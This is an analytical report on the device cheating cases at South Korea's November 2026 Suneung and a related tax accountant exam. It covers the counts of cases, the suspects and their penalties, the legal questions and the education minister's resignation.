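The first figures, on the afternoon of the exam, covered only phones that the disaster alerts had exposed. *Tiny camera found on CSAT test-taker* (Jung, 2026) reported 35 of these. That evening, vice education minister Choi Eun-ok announced 98 cases of all kinds, and the ministry raised the total to 111 the next day.

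| Count | 8:30 alert | 2:21 alert | 2:57 alert | Other checks | Suspected use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon of 19 November | 22 | 10 | 3 | not reported | not reported | 35 |
| Evening of 19 November | 31 | 11 | 7 | 44 | 5 | 98 |
| 20 November | 31 | 11 | 12 | 52 | 5 | 111 |

The count of 98 cases covered only the first four periods, as a ministry official explained in The Korea Times' *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT* (2026). Five of the 13 cases added overnight belonged to the 2:57 alert, not the fifth period, so schools must have reported or confirmed them late.

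By 25 November the total was 112, according to a ministry report to parliament described in *수능 스마트기기 부정행위 112건 적발...지난해보다 3.6배 늘어* (박, 2026). The ministry has published a breakdown by detection method only for the 111.

위키트리 reports that Seoul had 20 of the 54 alert cases and 18 of the 52 that other checks found. Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, had 8 of the alert cases and 12 of the others, although it normally has more test-takers. Supervisors in Seoul may have searched harder, or more people there may have carried devices.

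### The 106 people who only had a device

Apart from the five suspected users, the ministry recorded people only for having a device. *전자기기 관련 부정행위 적발 111건으로 늘어* (이, 2026) reports that on 20 November the ministry was still identifying the items they had brought.

*2027수능 부정행위 98명 적발... 초소형 카메라·스마트안경까지 발견돼* (이, 2026) describes two of the cases. In Seoul's Jung district, staff found a power bank and wireless earphones in bags in the corridor and sent the owners out of the exam. In the Seocho district, a phone was found in the insole of a test-taker's shoe during the mathematics paper. A student could easily forget earphones in a bag, but is unlikely to forget a phone under their foot. No report identifies the shoe case as one of the five suspected uses, and if it isn't one, it counts the same as the earphones.

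The 31 phones that rang at 8:30 a.m. are the easiest to explain innocently, because proctors were still checking people and collecting devices. Anyone planning to cheat could also have known that this alert was coming.

The 23 phones that rang in the afternoon are harder to explain. A working phone that was on at 8:30 should have rung then, so the owners of most of these phones probably switched them on later. Some may have read their messages at lunch and put their phones back in their bags, while others may have wanted to use them in the exam.

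Jung reports that the authorities announced the 2:21 alert in advance but not the one at 2:57. Someone trying to avoid the alarms could have kept a phone off until 2:21 had passed and then switched it on. A few of the 12 phones that rang at 2:57 may have been switched on this way. But the 2:21 alert came a minute after the English paper ended, and some phones may have rung then without being noticed in the noise of the break.

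The ministry did not list any of these 54 people as suspected users. The alerts led to almost half of the 111 cases, but apparently to none of the five most serious ones.

### The five suspected uses

| Place | Device | How staff noticed | What the test-taker said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheonan | Smart glasses | Suspicious behaviour during and after the mathematics paper | Admitted wearing them |
| Yongin, Gyeonggi | Small camera and wireless earphones | Hunched posture during the mathematics paper | Admitted the allegations; had felt anxious |
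| Seoul | Phone, to photograph an exam paper | Not public | Not public |
| Seoul | Phone in a restroom | Not public | Not public |
| Gyeonggi | Phone in a restroom | Not public | Not public |

The ministry treats anyone who wears smart glasses during the exam as having used them, 위키트리 reports, so the Cheonan case would be on the list even if the glasses had been switched off. The Korea Times describes the five as caught red-handed using devices, while 이 describes them as caught trying to use them.

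### Smart glasses in Cheonan

The test-taker in Cheonan, a city in South Chungcheong Province, was a 20-year-old high school graduate. 세계일보 reported that during the mathematics paper the test-taker wrote numbers on the answer sheet without working out the questions, reached for the frame of their glasses and went to the restroom twice. After the paper ended, the test-taker pulled a hood low, lay face down on the desk and hurriedly pushed something into a pocket. A proctor became suspicious and asked for the glasses, and the test-taker calmly handed over an ordinary horn-rimmed pair.

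The test-taker may have shown proctors the ordinary pair when they inspected all the glasses on the desks that morning, then switched to the smart glasses later, as the applicant at Yonsei University did in October. No report confirms this, and a proctor may instead have looked at the smart glasses without recognizing them.

Some early reports, including one in 파이낸셜뉴스, said staff caught the test-taker at about 1:56 p.m., during the English paper. This seems to be when the school called the police, almost two hours after the mathematics paper ended. Police questioned the test-taker that day. The test-taker admitted wearing smart glasses in the mathematics paper, according to 서울신문's *스마트안경 이용한 20대 수능 수험생 적발… 경찰 조사 후 귀가·증거물 분석 예정* (2026).

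Of the five cases, this one probably has the strongest circumstantial evidence of AI cheating. Someone reading answers off a lens doesn't need to write any working, and a reporter wearing AI glasses scored 90 on the same paper. But people who have given up on mathematics also fill in answers without working, and a human helper could have sent answers to the glasses. 위키트리 reports that police planned to look into whether there was a helper.

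A high score on the mathematics answer sheet would rule out blind guessing, but it would not prove that the answers came from AI. About 21 of the 30 questions are multiple choice, and a person who guesses blindly gets about four of those right and almost none of the short-answer questions.

### A camera and earphones in Yongin

The test-taker in Yongin, a city south of Seoul, was a 20-year-old retaking the Suneung. During the mathematics paper, a proctor noticed that the test-taker kept hunching over. The test-taker had a camera slightly smaller than a palm and a pair of ordinary Bluetooth earphones, and staff found a tablet in the test-taker's bag in the corridor. All the devices were switched on, according to 위키트리.

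A spokesperson for the provincial education office described the camera as "visible to the naked eye", though news reports called it "tiny". It must have been much bigger than the one inside Han's correction tape dispenser. Its size may also explain why the test-taker hunched, since they had to hide the camera while pointing it at the page.

Police questioned the test-taker for more than five hours that evening. The test-taker said they were anxious about retaking the exam and had bought the equipment a few days earlier. Han had confessed four days before the Suneung, so the confession may have given the test-taker the idea, though no one has reported that it did.

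The test-taker admitted all the allegations, 위키트리 reports. But at that stage police described the offence as sitting the exam with the camera, earphones and other devices, so the admission may not cover receiving answers. They still planned to examine the devices to find out whether the camera had taken pictures, anything had been sent out of the room or anyone had helped.

An examinee could have used the camera, tablet and earphones for every step of cheating with AI, but could equally have used them to get answers from a friend at home who was good at mathematics. Because public Wi-Fi was off, using AI would also have required another connection or an AI model running on the tablet. The reports do not say whether the tablet had either.

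### Three phones in Seoul and Gyeonggi

The ministry has said very little about the other three cases. One person in Seoul photographed an exam paper with a phone, and two others, one in Seoul and one in Gyeonggi, used phones in restrooms, according to Jung.

Someone could use a photograph of the paper to get answers from AI, but could use it just as well to ask a friend. Police could probably determine whether AI was used by finding out where the test-taker sent the picture, if anywhere.

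The restroom cases have a weaker link to AI. The exam paper stays in the exam room, so to ask an AI about a question, the test-taker would have to remember it or have photographed it beforehand. Looking up a formula or reading a message from a friend would be easier. The extra corridor supervisors may have noticed these cases, but this is a guess.

### Five cases and four police calls

On 23 November Hong Seok-gi, head of the National Office of Investigation, said police were investigating four emergency calls from Suneung sites (안, 2026, *경찰, 수능 스마트기기 부정행위 4건 본격 수사*). The police emergency number, 112, is unrelated to the ministry's count of 112 cases.

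Cheonan and Yongin account for two of the calls. The other two probably concern phone cases on the ministry's list, which would leave one suspected use that nobody reported through an emergency call. That is plausible, because on 20 November it was still undecided whether all five cases would go to the police. But police have not publicly matched the calls to the ministry's cases, and one call could be about something else, such as the phone in the shoe. Either way, the two lists overlap, so there were fewer than nine separate incidents between them.

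By 5 December, neither the police nor the review committee seems to have published any findings on the five cases. The ministry and KICE use the committee to decide on penalties. Choi promised that the committee would finish its work, including appeals, before the scores come out on 11 December.

### Was there more cheating than in 2025?

About 490,000 people sat the Suneung. 이 reports that 54,338 people, or 9.97 percent, were absent. The 111 device cases amount to about one in 4,400 test-takers, and the five suspected uses to about one in 98,000. Roughly the same number sat the exam in 2025, so the two years' counts are easy to compare.

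| Type of cheating | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart devices | 31 | 112 |
| Simple electronic devices | 53 | 51 |
| Writing answers after time was up | 102 | 127 |
| Breaking the answer-sheet rules in the fourth period | 74 | 127 |
| Other, including ignoring proctors' instructions | 19 | 57 |
| **Total** | **279** | **474** |

These are the ministry's figures as of 25 November, with the 2025 numbers calculated from the changes that 박 gives. Smart-device cases rose 3.6-fold, from 31 to 112, as headlines reported, but this leaves out simple electronic devices, which the ministry counts separately. Together, the two kinds of device case rose from 84 to 163, slightly less than double. This comparison is safer because it does not depend on whether supervisors classed a device as "smart" or "simple". Comparing the 111 with the 84 would be wrong, since the 84 includes simple devices and the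 111 apparently does not.

The rise is too large to be chance, but much of it probably comes from stricter supervision. The headline of 장 (2026), *감독 대폭 강화하자 올해 수능 부정행위 70% 급증…스마트기기 적발 3.6배 늘어*, makes the same connection. The best evidence is that cheating without any device, by writing after time was up or breaking the answer-sheet rules, also rose by 44 percent, from 176 cases to 254. AI can't explain that increase. Most likely, the thousands of extra supervisors, and proctors who knew that the whole country was watching, overlooked fewer violations.

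If stricter supervision had the same effect on device cases, the 84 cases in 2025 would have become about 121. Adding the 54 phones that the alerts exposed gives 175, which is more than the actual 163. So stricter supervision and the alerts can explain the figures without any increase in the number of people carrying devices.

This calculation is rough. Supervisors were looking specifically for devices, so the effect on device cases may have been larger than 44 percent. Proctors would also have found some of the 54 phones without an alert. Neither is a strong reason to think that more people brought devices than in 2025. The number may even have fallen, since the government had spent four days warning people.

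Forgotten phones probably also account for a good part of the rise. In 2025 there were no alerts, so a muted phone could stay in a bag all day without anyone recording it. If just one test-taker in 10,000 forgot to hand in a switched-on phone, there would be 49 such phones, close to the number that rang. Even rare forgetfulness could therefore explain the count, though this doesn't prove that the owners forgot their phones.

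These findings do not show whether AI cheating rose. The most helpful figure would be the number of suspected uses in 2025, which the ministry does not seem to have published.

### What the count misses

The count includes only devices that somebody noticed. The alerts could not detect a phone that was off during all three, or a camera or pair of smart glasses without its own mobile connection. Finding those devices depended mainly on the proctors and the signal monitoring.

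The afternoon alerts made 23 more phones ring, which gives some idea of how much the other checks missed. By 2:21 p.m., proctors had already collected phones and inspected people twice, and staff had been monitoring signals. Some of the 23 phones were in bags in the corridor, where proctors may not have looked. There is no similar test for cameras and glasses.

Proctors caught the test-takers in Cheonan and Yongin largely by noticing their strange behaviour. A calmer person with better-hidden equipment might have got through, as Han did twice from seats near the front. Four days before Han's confession, *AI smart glasses test Korea's ability to prevent CSAT cheating* (Jung, 2026) reported that teachers doubted the checks could reliably distinguish AI glasses from ordinary ones. The emergency rules added many more checks, but most still relied on a person recognising a device by eye.

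The count also cannot show how many people decided not to cheat. Absences rose by 3,042 from 2025, and 이 mentions the view that strict supervision contributed. A few of the absentees may have planned to cheat and stayed home instead. But the increase is far larger than the number of device cases in either year, and people skip the Suneung for many other reasons, such as expecting an early-admission place that doesn't require it.

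The authorities may still find some of the people they missed. *수능 스마트기기 부정행위 112건…대학 합격 예정자 답안도 전수 재검토* (정, 2026) reports a plan to re-examine the answers of everyone due to be admitted to a university. On exam day, the prime minister also ordered officials to keep the 2025 exam papers, which they would normally have destroyed after a year.

The exam papers could be more useful than the scores for detecting cheating, because people usually work out mathematics problems in the margins. Someone who got the hardest questions right and left the margins blank would deserve a closer look. Some strong students do a lot in their heads, though, and a careful cheat could copy out the AI's working along with the answer.

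## What punishments do the suspects face?

Han has lost his pass in the tax accountant exam and cannot take it again for five years. He also faces a criminal case in which the main charge carries up to five years in prison. The five people suspected of using devices in the Suneung could lose their results and be barred from next year's exam, and a bill in parliament could bar some of them for ten years.

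Exam penalties are separate from criminal ones. An exam authority can cancel a result once it establishes that someone broke the exam rules, without waiting for a conviction. For a conviction, a court has to find that the person committed an offence, which is much harder to prove. Someone who forgot to hand in a phone can therefore have that year's result cancelled without having committed a crime.

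### Han's cancelled pass

Under the Tax Accountant Act, anyone who cheats has their exam voided and cannot take it again for five years from the date of the decision. The National Tax Service decides on the penalty through its qualification review committee.

On the day of the confession, the finance ministry said it wanted to suspend Han's certificate. The authorities normally establish the facts before punishing anyone, but the ministry thought the confession justified moving faster, according to the business news site 뉴스웨이. The tax service still had to give Han a hearing. Its committee cancelled the pass on 8 December, 23 days after the confession, 김 reports.

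If the first stage stays in April, the ban will keep Han out of five exams, from 2027 to 2031. The ban covers only the tax exam, so any penalty for the accountant exam, in which Han also admits cheating, would need a separate decision.

Nobody will take Han's place on the list. The tax service said 721 successful candidates remain, more than the required 700, and the pass line has not moved. This may weaken a lawsuit tax exam candidates plan to bring against HRDK for failing to catch the cheating. Someone who failed would find it hard to argue that Han had taken their place, though they could claim for other harm.

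### Possessing and using a device in the Suneung

Before the Suneung, the education ministry said that anyone who brought smart glasses into a test site would have their result cancelled. Anyone who wore or used them during the exam would also be barred from the following year's Suneung. Under these rules, the test-taker in Cheonan, who admits wearing smart glasses, could not sit the exam again until November 2028.

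Even the lighter penalty, a cancelled result, rules out regular admission for that year and can make a student lose an early-admission place that depends on minimum Suneung grades.

The review committee's deadline is 11 December, the day the scores come out. If the committee missed it, universities might already be choosing students using results that the committee then cancelled.

### The ten-year ban

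The government announced on 17 November that it wanted to raise the ban for serious cheating from one year to ten. The change requires parliament to amend the Higher Education Act. The ruling Democratic Party supported the plan and promised to pass the bill during the current session.

A subcommittee approved the bill on 30 November, and the full education committee did so on 2 December. The legislation and judiciary committee passed it on 8 December, according to *수능 중대 부정행위 '10년 응시 제한' 법안, 법사위 통과* (나, 2026). It still needed a vote of the full parliament to become law.

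The subcommittee's version, described in *수능 중대 부정행위 10년 응시 제한⋯교육위 소위 통과* (조, 2026), defines serious cheating as using an electronic device during the exam to photograph or send questions or answers, or to exchange information that helps with the answers. Getting that information from AI also counts.

| Conduct | Penalty on 19 November | Penalty under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing a banned device | Result void (the ministry's rule for smart glasses) | Result void, one-year ban |
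| Using a device to photograph questions or get answers | Result void, one-year ban | Result void, ten-year ban |
| Sitting the exam for someone else, or using leaked questions | Result void, one-year ban | Result void, ten-year ban |

Minor violations, such as ignoring a proctor's instructions, would only void the result.

The first row is odd because the ministry had said that merely possessing smart glasses would void the result, with no ban, while 조 and The Korea Herald's *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing 10-yr ban for cheating* (2026) both say that possession would bring a one-year ban under the bill. If they are right, the bill would also be harsher on people who forgot they had a device, and there are far more of them than suspected users. 조 describes the one-year ban as the existing penalty, so lawmakers may not have meant to change anything.

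The reports also differ on whether the authorities could vary the length of the ban. 조 describes a ban of ten years, while 이데일리's *수능 부정행위 적발되면 최대 10년 응시 제한…AI 활용도 포함* (2026) describes a ban of up to ten years. Under a fixed ban, someone who photographed a single question would be banned for as long as someone who copied a whole paper.

The definition would also make evidence from a device more important. The ministry counts wearing smart glasses as using them, but the ten-year ban seems to require proof that the test-taker photographed something or exchanged information. A test-taker whose glasses were switched off would therefore have a good argument against the ban. The ban does not depend on AI, so someone who received answers from a friend could not make that argument.

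The bill's ten-year ban would begin the year after the exam, so a 20-year-old caught cheating in November 2026 could not sit the Suneung again until November 2037, at about 31. They could still apply to university through the many early-admission programmes that do not require the Suneung. The bill would also apply the same rules to cheating in universities' own admission tests.

The government and the ruling party also want universities to expel students found to have cheated in the Suneung and to restrict their readmission. The proposal could deter people who expect to be safe once admitted, but 조 does not include it among the bill's terms.

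### Could the ban apply to people caught on 19 November?

The bill is meant to cover the Suneung suspects. 김 (2026), in *수능 AI 부정행위 땐 ‘10년’ 응시 제한*, reports that it would apply from the "2027" Suneung, held on 19 November 2026. The subcommittee's version would also have covered cheating in the previous two years' exams if the authorities discovered it after that date. The education committee left it to the judiciary committee to consider whether the law could apply to past exams.

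A retroactive ban could face a constitutional challenge. South Korea's constitution forbids punishing someone for an act that was not a crime at the time, but this rule may not cover an exam ban, which is an administrative penalty. The Constitutional Court also protects people's reasonable reliance on existing law, and it generally allows a new law to impose worse consequences for past conduct only when the public interest is very strong.

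Lee Hye-sook, a senior education ministry official, said on 18 November that the risk would be much smaller if the law gave the ban a clear basis and specified whom it covered, according to the news site 아이뉴스24. Such a law would help against an objection that the ban was vague, but it would do little against the objection that the law came after the exam.

The case for applying the new ban to the November suspects seems weak, though a court could decide otherwise. On exam day, the ministry's own rules still set a one-year ban. The government can argue that nobody has a legitimate interest in a lighter penalty for cheating, and that it announced its plan for the new ban two days before the exam, but announcing the plan did not make it law.

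There was also little time to pass the law. The headline of 박 (2026), *AI 수능 부정 ‘10년 응시 제한’ 3주 내 입법해야 가능?*, raises the question of whether parliament would have to pass it within three weeks, roughly when the scores would be released. According to the article, it is also difficult to prove that people caught with devices intended to cheat.

### Obstruction of official duties by deception

The main criminal charge is obstruction of official duties by deception, which means using trickery or other dishonest means to hinder public officials in their lawful work. Under Article 137 of the Criminal Act, the maximum penalty is five years in prison or a fine of 10 million won (about $7,500).

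If a court convicted Han of separate offences for separate exams, it could raise the maximum sentence by half, to seven and a half years. It could also reduce his sentence because he turned himself in. Neither rule is much help in predicting the sentence he would get.

South Korean courts have long applied the offence to exams. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that a man had committed it by posing as his brother to take a motorbike licence test. Police also used the charge against students in the 2004 Suneung phone scandal.

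Two Supreme Court decisions about prisons are more helpful for telling a broken exam rule from a crime. In 2003 the court held that a prisoner who merely evades the guards to break a rule does not commit this offence, because catching rule-breakers is part of the guards' job. In 2005 it held that a lawyer had committed it by using client meetings to smuggle mobile phones into a detention centre. The difference is whether someone actively uses a trick that officials would be unlikely to discover even if they did their job properly.

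By that standard, a phone forgotten in a bag is not a crime. Han's conduct looks much more like the lawyer's. 아이뉴스24 reports that he told police he hid the camera in a correction tape dispenser, and that police found he had carried an iPhone into both stages in a band around his waist. It would be hard to argue that ordinary supervision should have uncovered all this.

The people caught during the Suneung may have a better defence. The Criminal Act does not punish an attempt at this offence, and the Supreme Court has held that the deception must actually prevent officials from doing their work or make it difficult. Suspects could argue that the proctors did their job by catching them. Prosecutors could reply that the deception had already worked for part of the exam, for instance if a suspect had shown the proctors ordinary glasses that morning.

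On 17 November the prosecution service told its offices to seek a formal trial, in principle, for anyone who tries to cheat with AI, smart glasses or tiny cameras, 세계일보 reports. This applies even to first offenders and people caught before the exam ends. In minor cases, the usual alternative to a trial is a fine imposed without a hearing.

In serious cases, such as organised cheating or cheating that affects who passes, prosecutors are to consider detention and ask for a prison sentence. Han's case clearly fits the second description. But these instructions bind prosecutors, not judges, and do not change what the prosecution has to prove.

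### Obstruction of business and fraud

Obstruction of business is a similar offence that covers work other than public officials' duties. It carries up to five years in prison or a fine of 15 million won. It is somewhat easier to prove, because courts require only a risk that the deception would interfere with the work.

Police are investigating this charge against the woman who wore smart glasses to the LEET, probably because an association of law schools runs that exam. On 18 November 서울신문 reported that police had not confirmed that she photographed or sent any questions, or that an AI had worked on them. Without such evidence, the case may depend on whether wearing the glasses was itself deceptive, and she says she did not know they were banned.

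Police suspect Han of both kinds of obstruction, according to 위키트리. HRDK was also preparing a complaint against him for obstruction of business. The overlap makes sense because HRDK is an agency with its own staff but runs the tax exam for the state. Prosecutors may have to decide whose work Han obstructed in each exam.

On the day of the confession, police said they were also considering a fraud charge. Fraud requires someone to gain property or a financial benefit by deceiving another person, and there is no report that Han had earned anything from the licence. Reports on the detention warrant mention the two obstruction charges but not fraud, so police may have dropped it, though these reports do not list every charge.

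### Why a court refused to detain Han

Police questioned Han on 17 November and applied on 26 November for a warrant to detain him while the investigation continued. English-language reports call this an arrest warrant. In South Korea, police apply to prosecutors for such a warrant, and prosecutors decide whether to request it from a court. In Han's case, prosecutors requested it on 30 November.

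Police thought Han might flee or destroy evidence. They pointed to damage to some of the devices he had handed in and also considered the seriousness of cheating in a state exam, according to The Korea Times.

A court can detain a suspect only if there is good reason to believe that the person committed a crime, and if the person has no fixed address, might destroy evidence or might flee. In weighing these grounds, the judge also considers the risk of another offence, any danger to victims or witnesses, and how serious the offence is, though seriousness alone does not justify detention.

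Judge Lee Jong-rok of the Seoul Central District Court heard the case on 3 December and refused the warrant that evening. The judge said it was hard to see a risk that Han would destroy evidence or flee, given his attitude to the investigation and the evidence already secured.

The damaged devices were a reasonable cause for suspicion, though Han's lawyer promised an explanation in a press release. But police already had the confession and the surviving equipment, so Han had less evidence left to destroy. The possibility of an unknown accomplice was probably a better argument for detention, because Han and the accomplice could have coordinated their stories.

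A day earlier, another Seoul court had ordered the detention of a test-taker accused of trying to cheat with AI in essay tests for Hanyang, Sungkyunkwan and Gachon universities. The court cited the seriousness of the offence and the risk that the suspect would flee or destroy evidence, according to 아이뉴스24. Police had arrested that suspect, whereas Han had turned himself in, which may be one reason the courts decided differently.

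In refusing the warrant, the judge decided only that Han could remain free during the investigation, and did not rule on whether he was guilty. On 8 December police still planned to send the case to prosecutors, who would then decide whether to charge him. Prosecutors could also request another warrant if new grounds emerged.

### The legal position of the Suneung suspects

Police have booked the Cheonan test-taker as a suspect for obstruction of official duties by deception. They let the test-taker go home after questioning.

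Reports from the following morning conflict on whether police were considering a detention warrant. 위키트리 wrote at 10:08 a.m. that they were, because of the seriousness of the case. Less than an hour later, a 뉴스핌 headline quoted police as saying they were not. The later report deserves more weight because it appears to address the question directly, although police may have changed their minds. There is no sign that they applied for a warrant afterwards.

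If the glasses contain photographs of the mathematics paper or messages with answers, those would be much stronger evidence of deception in a criminal case than the test-taker's admission of wearing them. Whether the answers came from AI would make little difference to the charge, since answers from a friend would also deceive the proctors.

Prosecutors do not appear to have charged any of the five suspected users of the devices in the Yongin case by early December.

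## Why did the education minister resign?

Choi Kyo-jin resigned as education minister on 22 November, three days after the Suneung. He cited the confusion over anti-cheating rules that had kept changing until the day before the exam. He had also drawn ridicule for telling parliament that, because of his age, he didn't think he could detect AI cheating. President Lee accepted the resignation within about an hour, which many people took as a dismissal.

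### How the rules changed

Until Han confessed, the ministry was preparing mainly for smart glasses. By mid-October it planned to have proctors inspect all glasses before each paper and to make videos teaching them to recognise AI glasses, according to *AI glasses raise cheating fears ahead of CSAT, putting teachers under pressure* (Jung, 2026). In Seoul on 11 November, an official from the Suneung's task force on smart glasses tried using a pair to answer exam questions. The ministry then had four days to deal with a different problem, a camera inside a correction tape dispenser.

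| Date | Days before the exam | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | 8 | Nothing new; the task force was still testing smart glasses |
| 15 November | 4 | Han confessed to using a miniature camera |
| 16 November | 3 | The ministry had given proctors guidance on hidden cameras; the government was considering a Wi-Fi shutdown and limits on phone signals |
| 17 November | 2 | The prime minister announced 8,400 more staff, stickers for buttons and a disaster alert; that night the president asked for more alerts |
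| 18 November | 1 | The ministry banned people's own pens, correction tape, erasers and pencil lead; new proctors trained online |

On Monday, test-takers knew only that more rules were coming. On Tuesday, the prime minister advised them not to wear buttons, which left them one full day to find other clothes.

The penalty for having smart glasses may also have been unclear. In October, Jung reported that merely having a pair would void the result and bring a one-year ban. Shortly before the exam, the ministry said the ban applied to people who wore or used them. Either the ministry softened the rule within a month or one of the accounts is wrong.

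### What test-takers said

The inspections worried people who wore ordinary horn-rimmed glasses, because many smart glasses have similar frames. Shin Ha-seong, a high school senior, said, "I'm anxious I might be wrongly suspected." *Students resentful of chaos caused by AI cheating fears* (Park, 2026) reports that Shin had heard of people switching to metal frames. The last-minute changes were not the only cause of this worry, since the ministry had planned the inspections a month earlier.

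The rules on clothing and stationery came much more suddenly. Yong Ye-jun, who also usually wears horn-rimmed glasses, told Park that the rules had kept changing that week. "I didn't even know what to pack," Yong said. Another test-taker, Hyun Bin, wore nothing with buttons except a coat, but doubted that the government had a real plan.

The disaster alerts added another uncertainty. After the president's order, test-takers knew that an alarm might go off during a paper, but not which paper. Most had probably never practised for that.

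Few of the students journalists interviewed thought the government should have done less. Two days before the exam, one student wanted earlier check-in and detectors that could find circuits and metal (Park, 2026, *How could we possibly detect them?*). Kim Tae-hoon, a senior in Namyangju, near Seoul, expected proctors to make mistakes and some cheats to go undetected. Yong partly blamed the government for failing to catch people who cheat with AI. According to Park's exam-day report, parents and test-takers thought the measures were inadequate but showed some effort.

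The government could not easily satisfy both complaints, because stricter checks would have given test-takers even more changes to absorb that week. If it had introduced the same rules in September, it could have addressed much of the complaint about late changes without weakening security.

### The extra work for proctors

Teachers had warned about the workload well before Han's confession. On 15 October, the National Union of Secondary Teachers launched a petition to improve working conditions for Suneung proctors. The union asked for extra staff to help inspect glasses, and for clear guidelines on how to handle disputes and who was responsible when something went wrong.

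The inspections alone were a lot of work. If half the people in a room of 28 wore glasses, checking each pair before each of four papers would mean 56 inspections, on top of handing out papers and checking identities. A student who objected could also delay everyone else.

Huh Jin-man, a teacher of 25 years who was due to proctor the exam, told Park that training would not enable proctors to spot AI tools right away. Huh worried that searches could unsettle students but still thought teachers should check them, for the sake of the honest majority. Another teacher, in his sixties, mentioned news reports of pea-sized cameras and asked, "How could we possibly detect them?" He was also unsure what a proctor could do if a student refused to cooperate, especially when a man was supervising girls.

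"If we stop students on suspicion of cheating, they'll say we ruined their CSAT," said Paek Young-sun, an elementary school teacher. Paek said that teachers had even been sued over this, but that people also blamed teachers for lax supervision if they ignored a suspicious student.

The government met some of the union's demands, but late. It announced the extra staff 33 days after the petition began, and the vice minister did not promise to protect proctors from complaints until the evening of the exam.

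### The dispute over postponing the exam

Some lawmakers wanted to postpone the Suneung until the government had stronger measures in place. On 16 November, Choi told parliament's education committee that a delay would cause "even a larger disruption" to students, ABC News reports.

A delay was possible. In November 2017, the government postponed the Suneung by a week after an earthquake struck the south-eastern city of Pohang the afternoon before the exam. It had to inspect damaged schools and find replacements for some of them, so it knew fairly clearly what it needed to do before the exam could go ahead. But in 2026, nobody could say when the measures would be strong enough.

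A week would have helped with the confusion, because proctors could have trained properly and families could have read the new rules before packing. It probably would have helped much less with detection. Choi had told parliament on 7 October that radio detectors could give errors because testing environments differ, and jamming needed a change in the law as well as testing.

A postponement would also have given cheaters another week to prepare. Han had just told the whole country that a small camera and an AI could beat the proctors, and the test-taker caught with a camera in Yongin had bought the equipment only a few days before the exam. Shin, who had wanted a postponement, made a similar point to Park, that without proper measures an extra week would just have meant more cheaters.

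Choi's decision to go ahead with the exam seems defensible, even though the staff were poorly trained. A delay would have moved the university admissions timetable for hundreds of thousands of people. It would have allowed better-organised checks, but those could still have missed a well-hidden camera.

### Could the ministry have prepared earlier?

Critics said that the ministry should have seen the problem coming, and it did foresee the problem with smart glasses. It warned schools about them in June, and by mid-October it knew that applicants at two universities had worn them in entrance exams. It also knew that, without radio detectors, it would have to rely on proctors to spot them. The union had by then publicly argued for more staff, and the case was already strong enough for the ministry to act without Han's confession.

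It is harder to judge whether officials should have foreseen cameras hidden in other objects. The publicly known cheating cases that year had mostly involved smart glasses, and correction tape is easier to think of after the confession. But tiny cameras were not new. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s education minister quits as AI cheating scandal exposes gaps* (2026) points to years of stalled rules on concealed cameras, a failure that extends well beyond one ministry. Researchers had also shown a year earlier that AI could get full marks in Suneung mathematics. Anyone who put these facts together could have predicted that someone would cheat with a hidden camera and AI, even if they couldn't have predicted the use of correction tape.

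The ban on people's own stationery is probably the best example of a missed opportunity. It needed no new technology or change in the law. The ministry could have put it in the exam plan in June, and hardly anyone would have minded.

The ministry had little choice but to change the rules after Han confessed. If it had kept the old ones and someone had then used a camera in a correction tape dispenser, the criticism would have been far worse. Choi was responsible for the lack of preparation, but some of that week's late changes came from the prime minister and the president.

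### Choi's remark about his age

At the same committee meeting on 16 November, a lawmaker asked Choi whether he was 100 percent confident that AI-assisted cheating could be detected. Choi, who is 72, replied, "I don't think I could, because of my age," according to IANS's *South Korea's Education Minister resigns over college exam chaos* (2026).

Jung (2026), in *Education minister resigns amid backlash over CSAT anti-cheating measures*, reports nearly the same answer but gives the question as whether Choi was confident that he could *prevent* such cheating. If so, the minister in charge of the exam was saying that he could not do his job. But if the question was about detection, he may have meant only that a man of his age would not notice a tiny camera, which is probably true of most younger people as well.

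The first version seems more likely, because The Straits Times' *South Korea's education minister quits over exam cheating chaos* (2026) and 아이뉴스24 also say the remark was about detection. It would also fit with his statement the same day that he was confident proctors would recognise smart glasses. He could have been confident that trained proctors would spot glasses without being confident that he could do so himself, or that they would spot every kind of device.

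Choi's answer was still very poor. Nobody could honestly have promised to detect all AI cheating, and he could have said so and explained what proctors can and can't see. Instead he gave a reason that made him sound out of his depth, three days before an exam for half a million people. Even Kim Moon-soo, a ruling-party lawmaker, said in parliament that test-takers might have to proctor one another.

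### The resignation

Politicians and teachers' groups continued to call for Choi's resignation after the exam. On the morning of Sunday, 22 November, 인사이트 reported that Choi, when asked about resigning, had said he would have to if the person who had appointed him told him to. The opposition People Power Party told him to resign voluntarily.

Choi announced his resignation a few hours later, around midday. In his statement, he said the changes just before the exam had inconvenienced test-takers and the public. He thanked the president, other ministries, proctors and families for helping the exam end without a major accident, according to 아이뉴스24. But he added, "I believe I cannot escape criticism that we failed to prepare in advance." He had been minister for 14 months.

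President Lee accepted the resignation about an hour after the announcement and formally approved Choi's removal that evening, 이데일리 reports. The speed led to speculation that Lee had in effect dismissed Choi, and 뉴스핌 described it that way the next day.

There is no public evidence that Lee asked Choi to resign. It is plausible, because Choi had said he would leave if told to and then resigned within hours. But Choi may also have decided for himself once the exam was over, and Lee may have seen no reason to keep him. Lee's quick acceptance is fairly weak evidence of who made the decision, because a minister who resigns after a week of public criticism will often have spoken to the president's office first.

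The ruling Democratic Party did little to defend Choi. On the day he resigned, it said it hoped for a successor with expertise who would listen to schools and win the public's trust, according to 이데일리. 뉴스핌 blamed the government for appointing him in 2025 despite doubts about his expertise.

The opposition wanted the president to take responsibility too. On 23 November, People Power Party leader Jang Dong-hyuk called the resignation "tail-cutting", a Korean expression for sacrificing a subordinate to protect those above. Jeong Jeom-sik, the party's leader in parliament, said that Choi should never have been appointed and that President Lee should apologise directly to test-takers, parents and the public, 아이뉴스24 reports.

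Jang cited the 111 device cases as evidence that the problem went beyond one minister, though the ministry suspected only five of the people involved of using a device. Jang also said test-takers feared that more cheaters had gone undetected.

Jang also accused President Lee of throwing money around and frightening test-takers with his plan for rewards, which had become firmer since the exam. On 21 November, Lee had said the reward for reporting Suneung cheating would be at least 100 million won per case, and in principle more if several people had cheated.

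### The review of national exams

Lee also ordered a comprehensive review of how the country runs its national exams and of the related laws. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, mentions the order together with Lee's acceptance of Choi's resignation, which makes the order look like a response to it.

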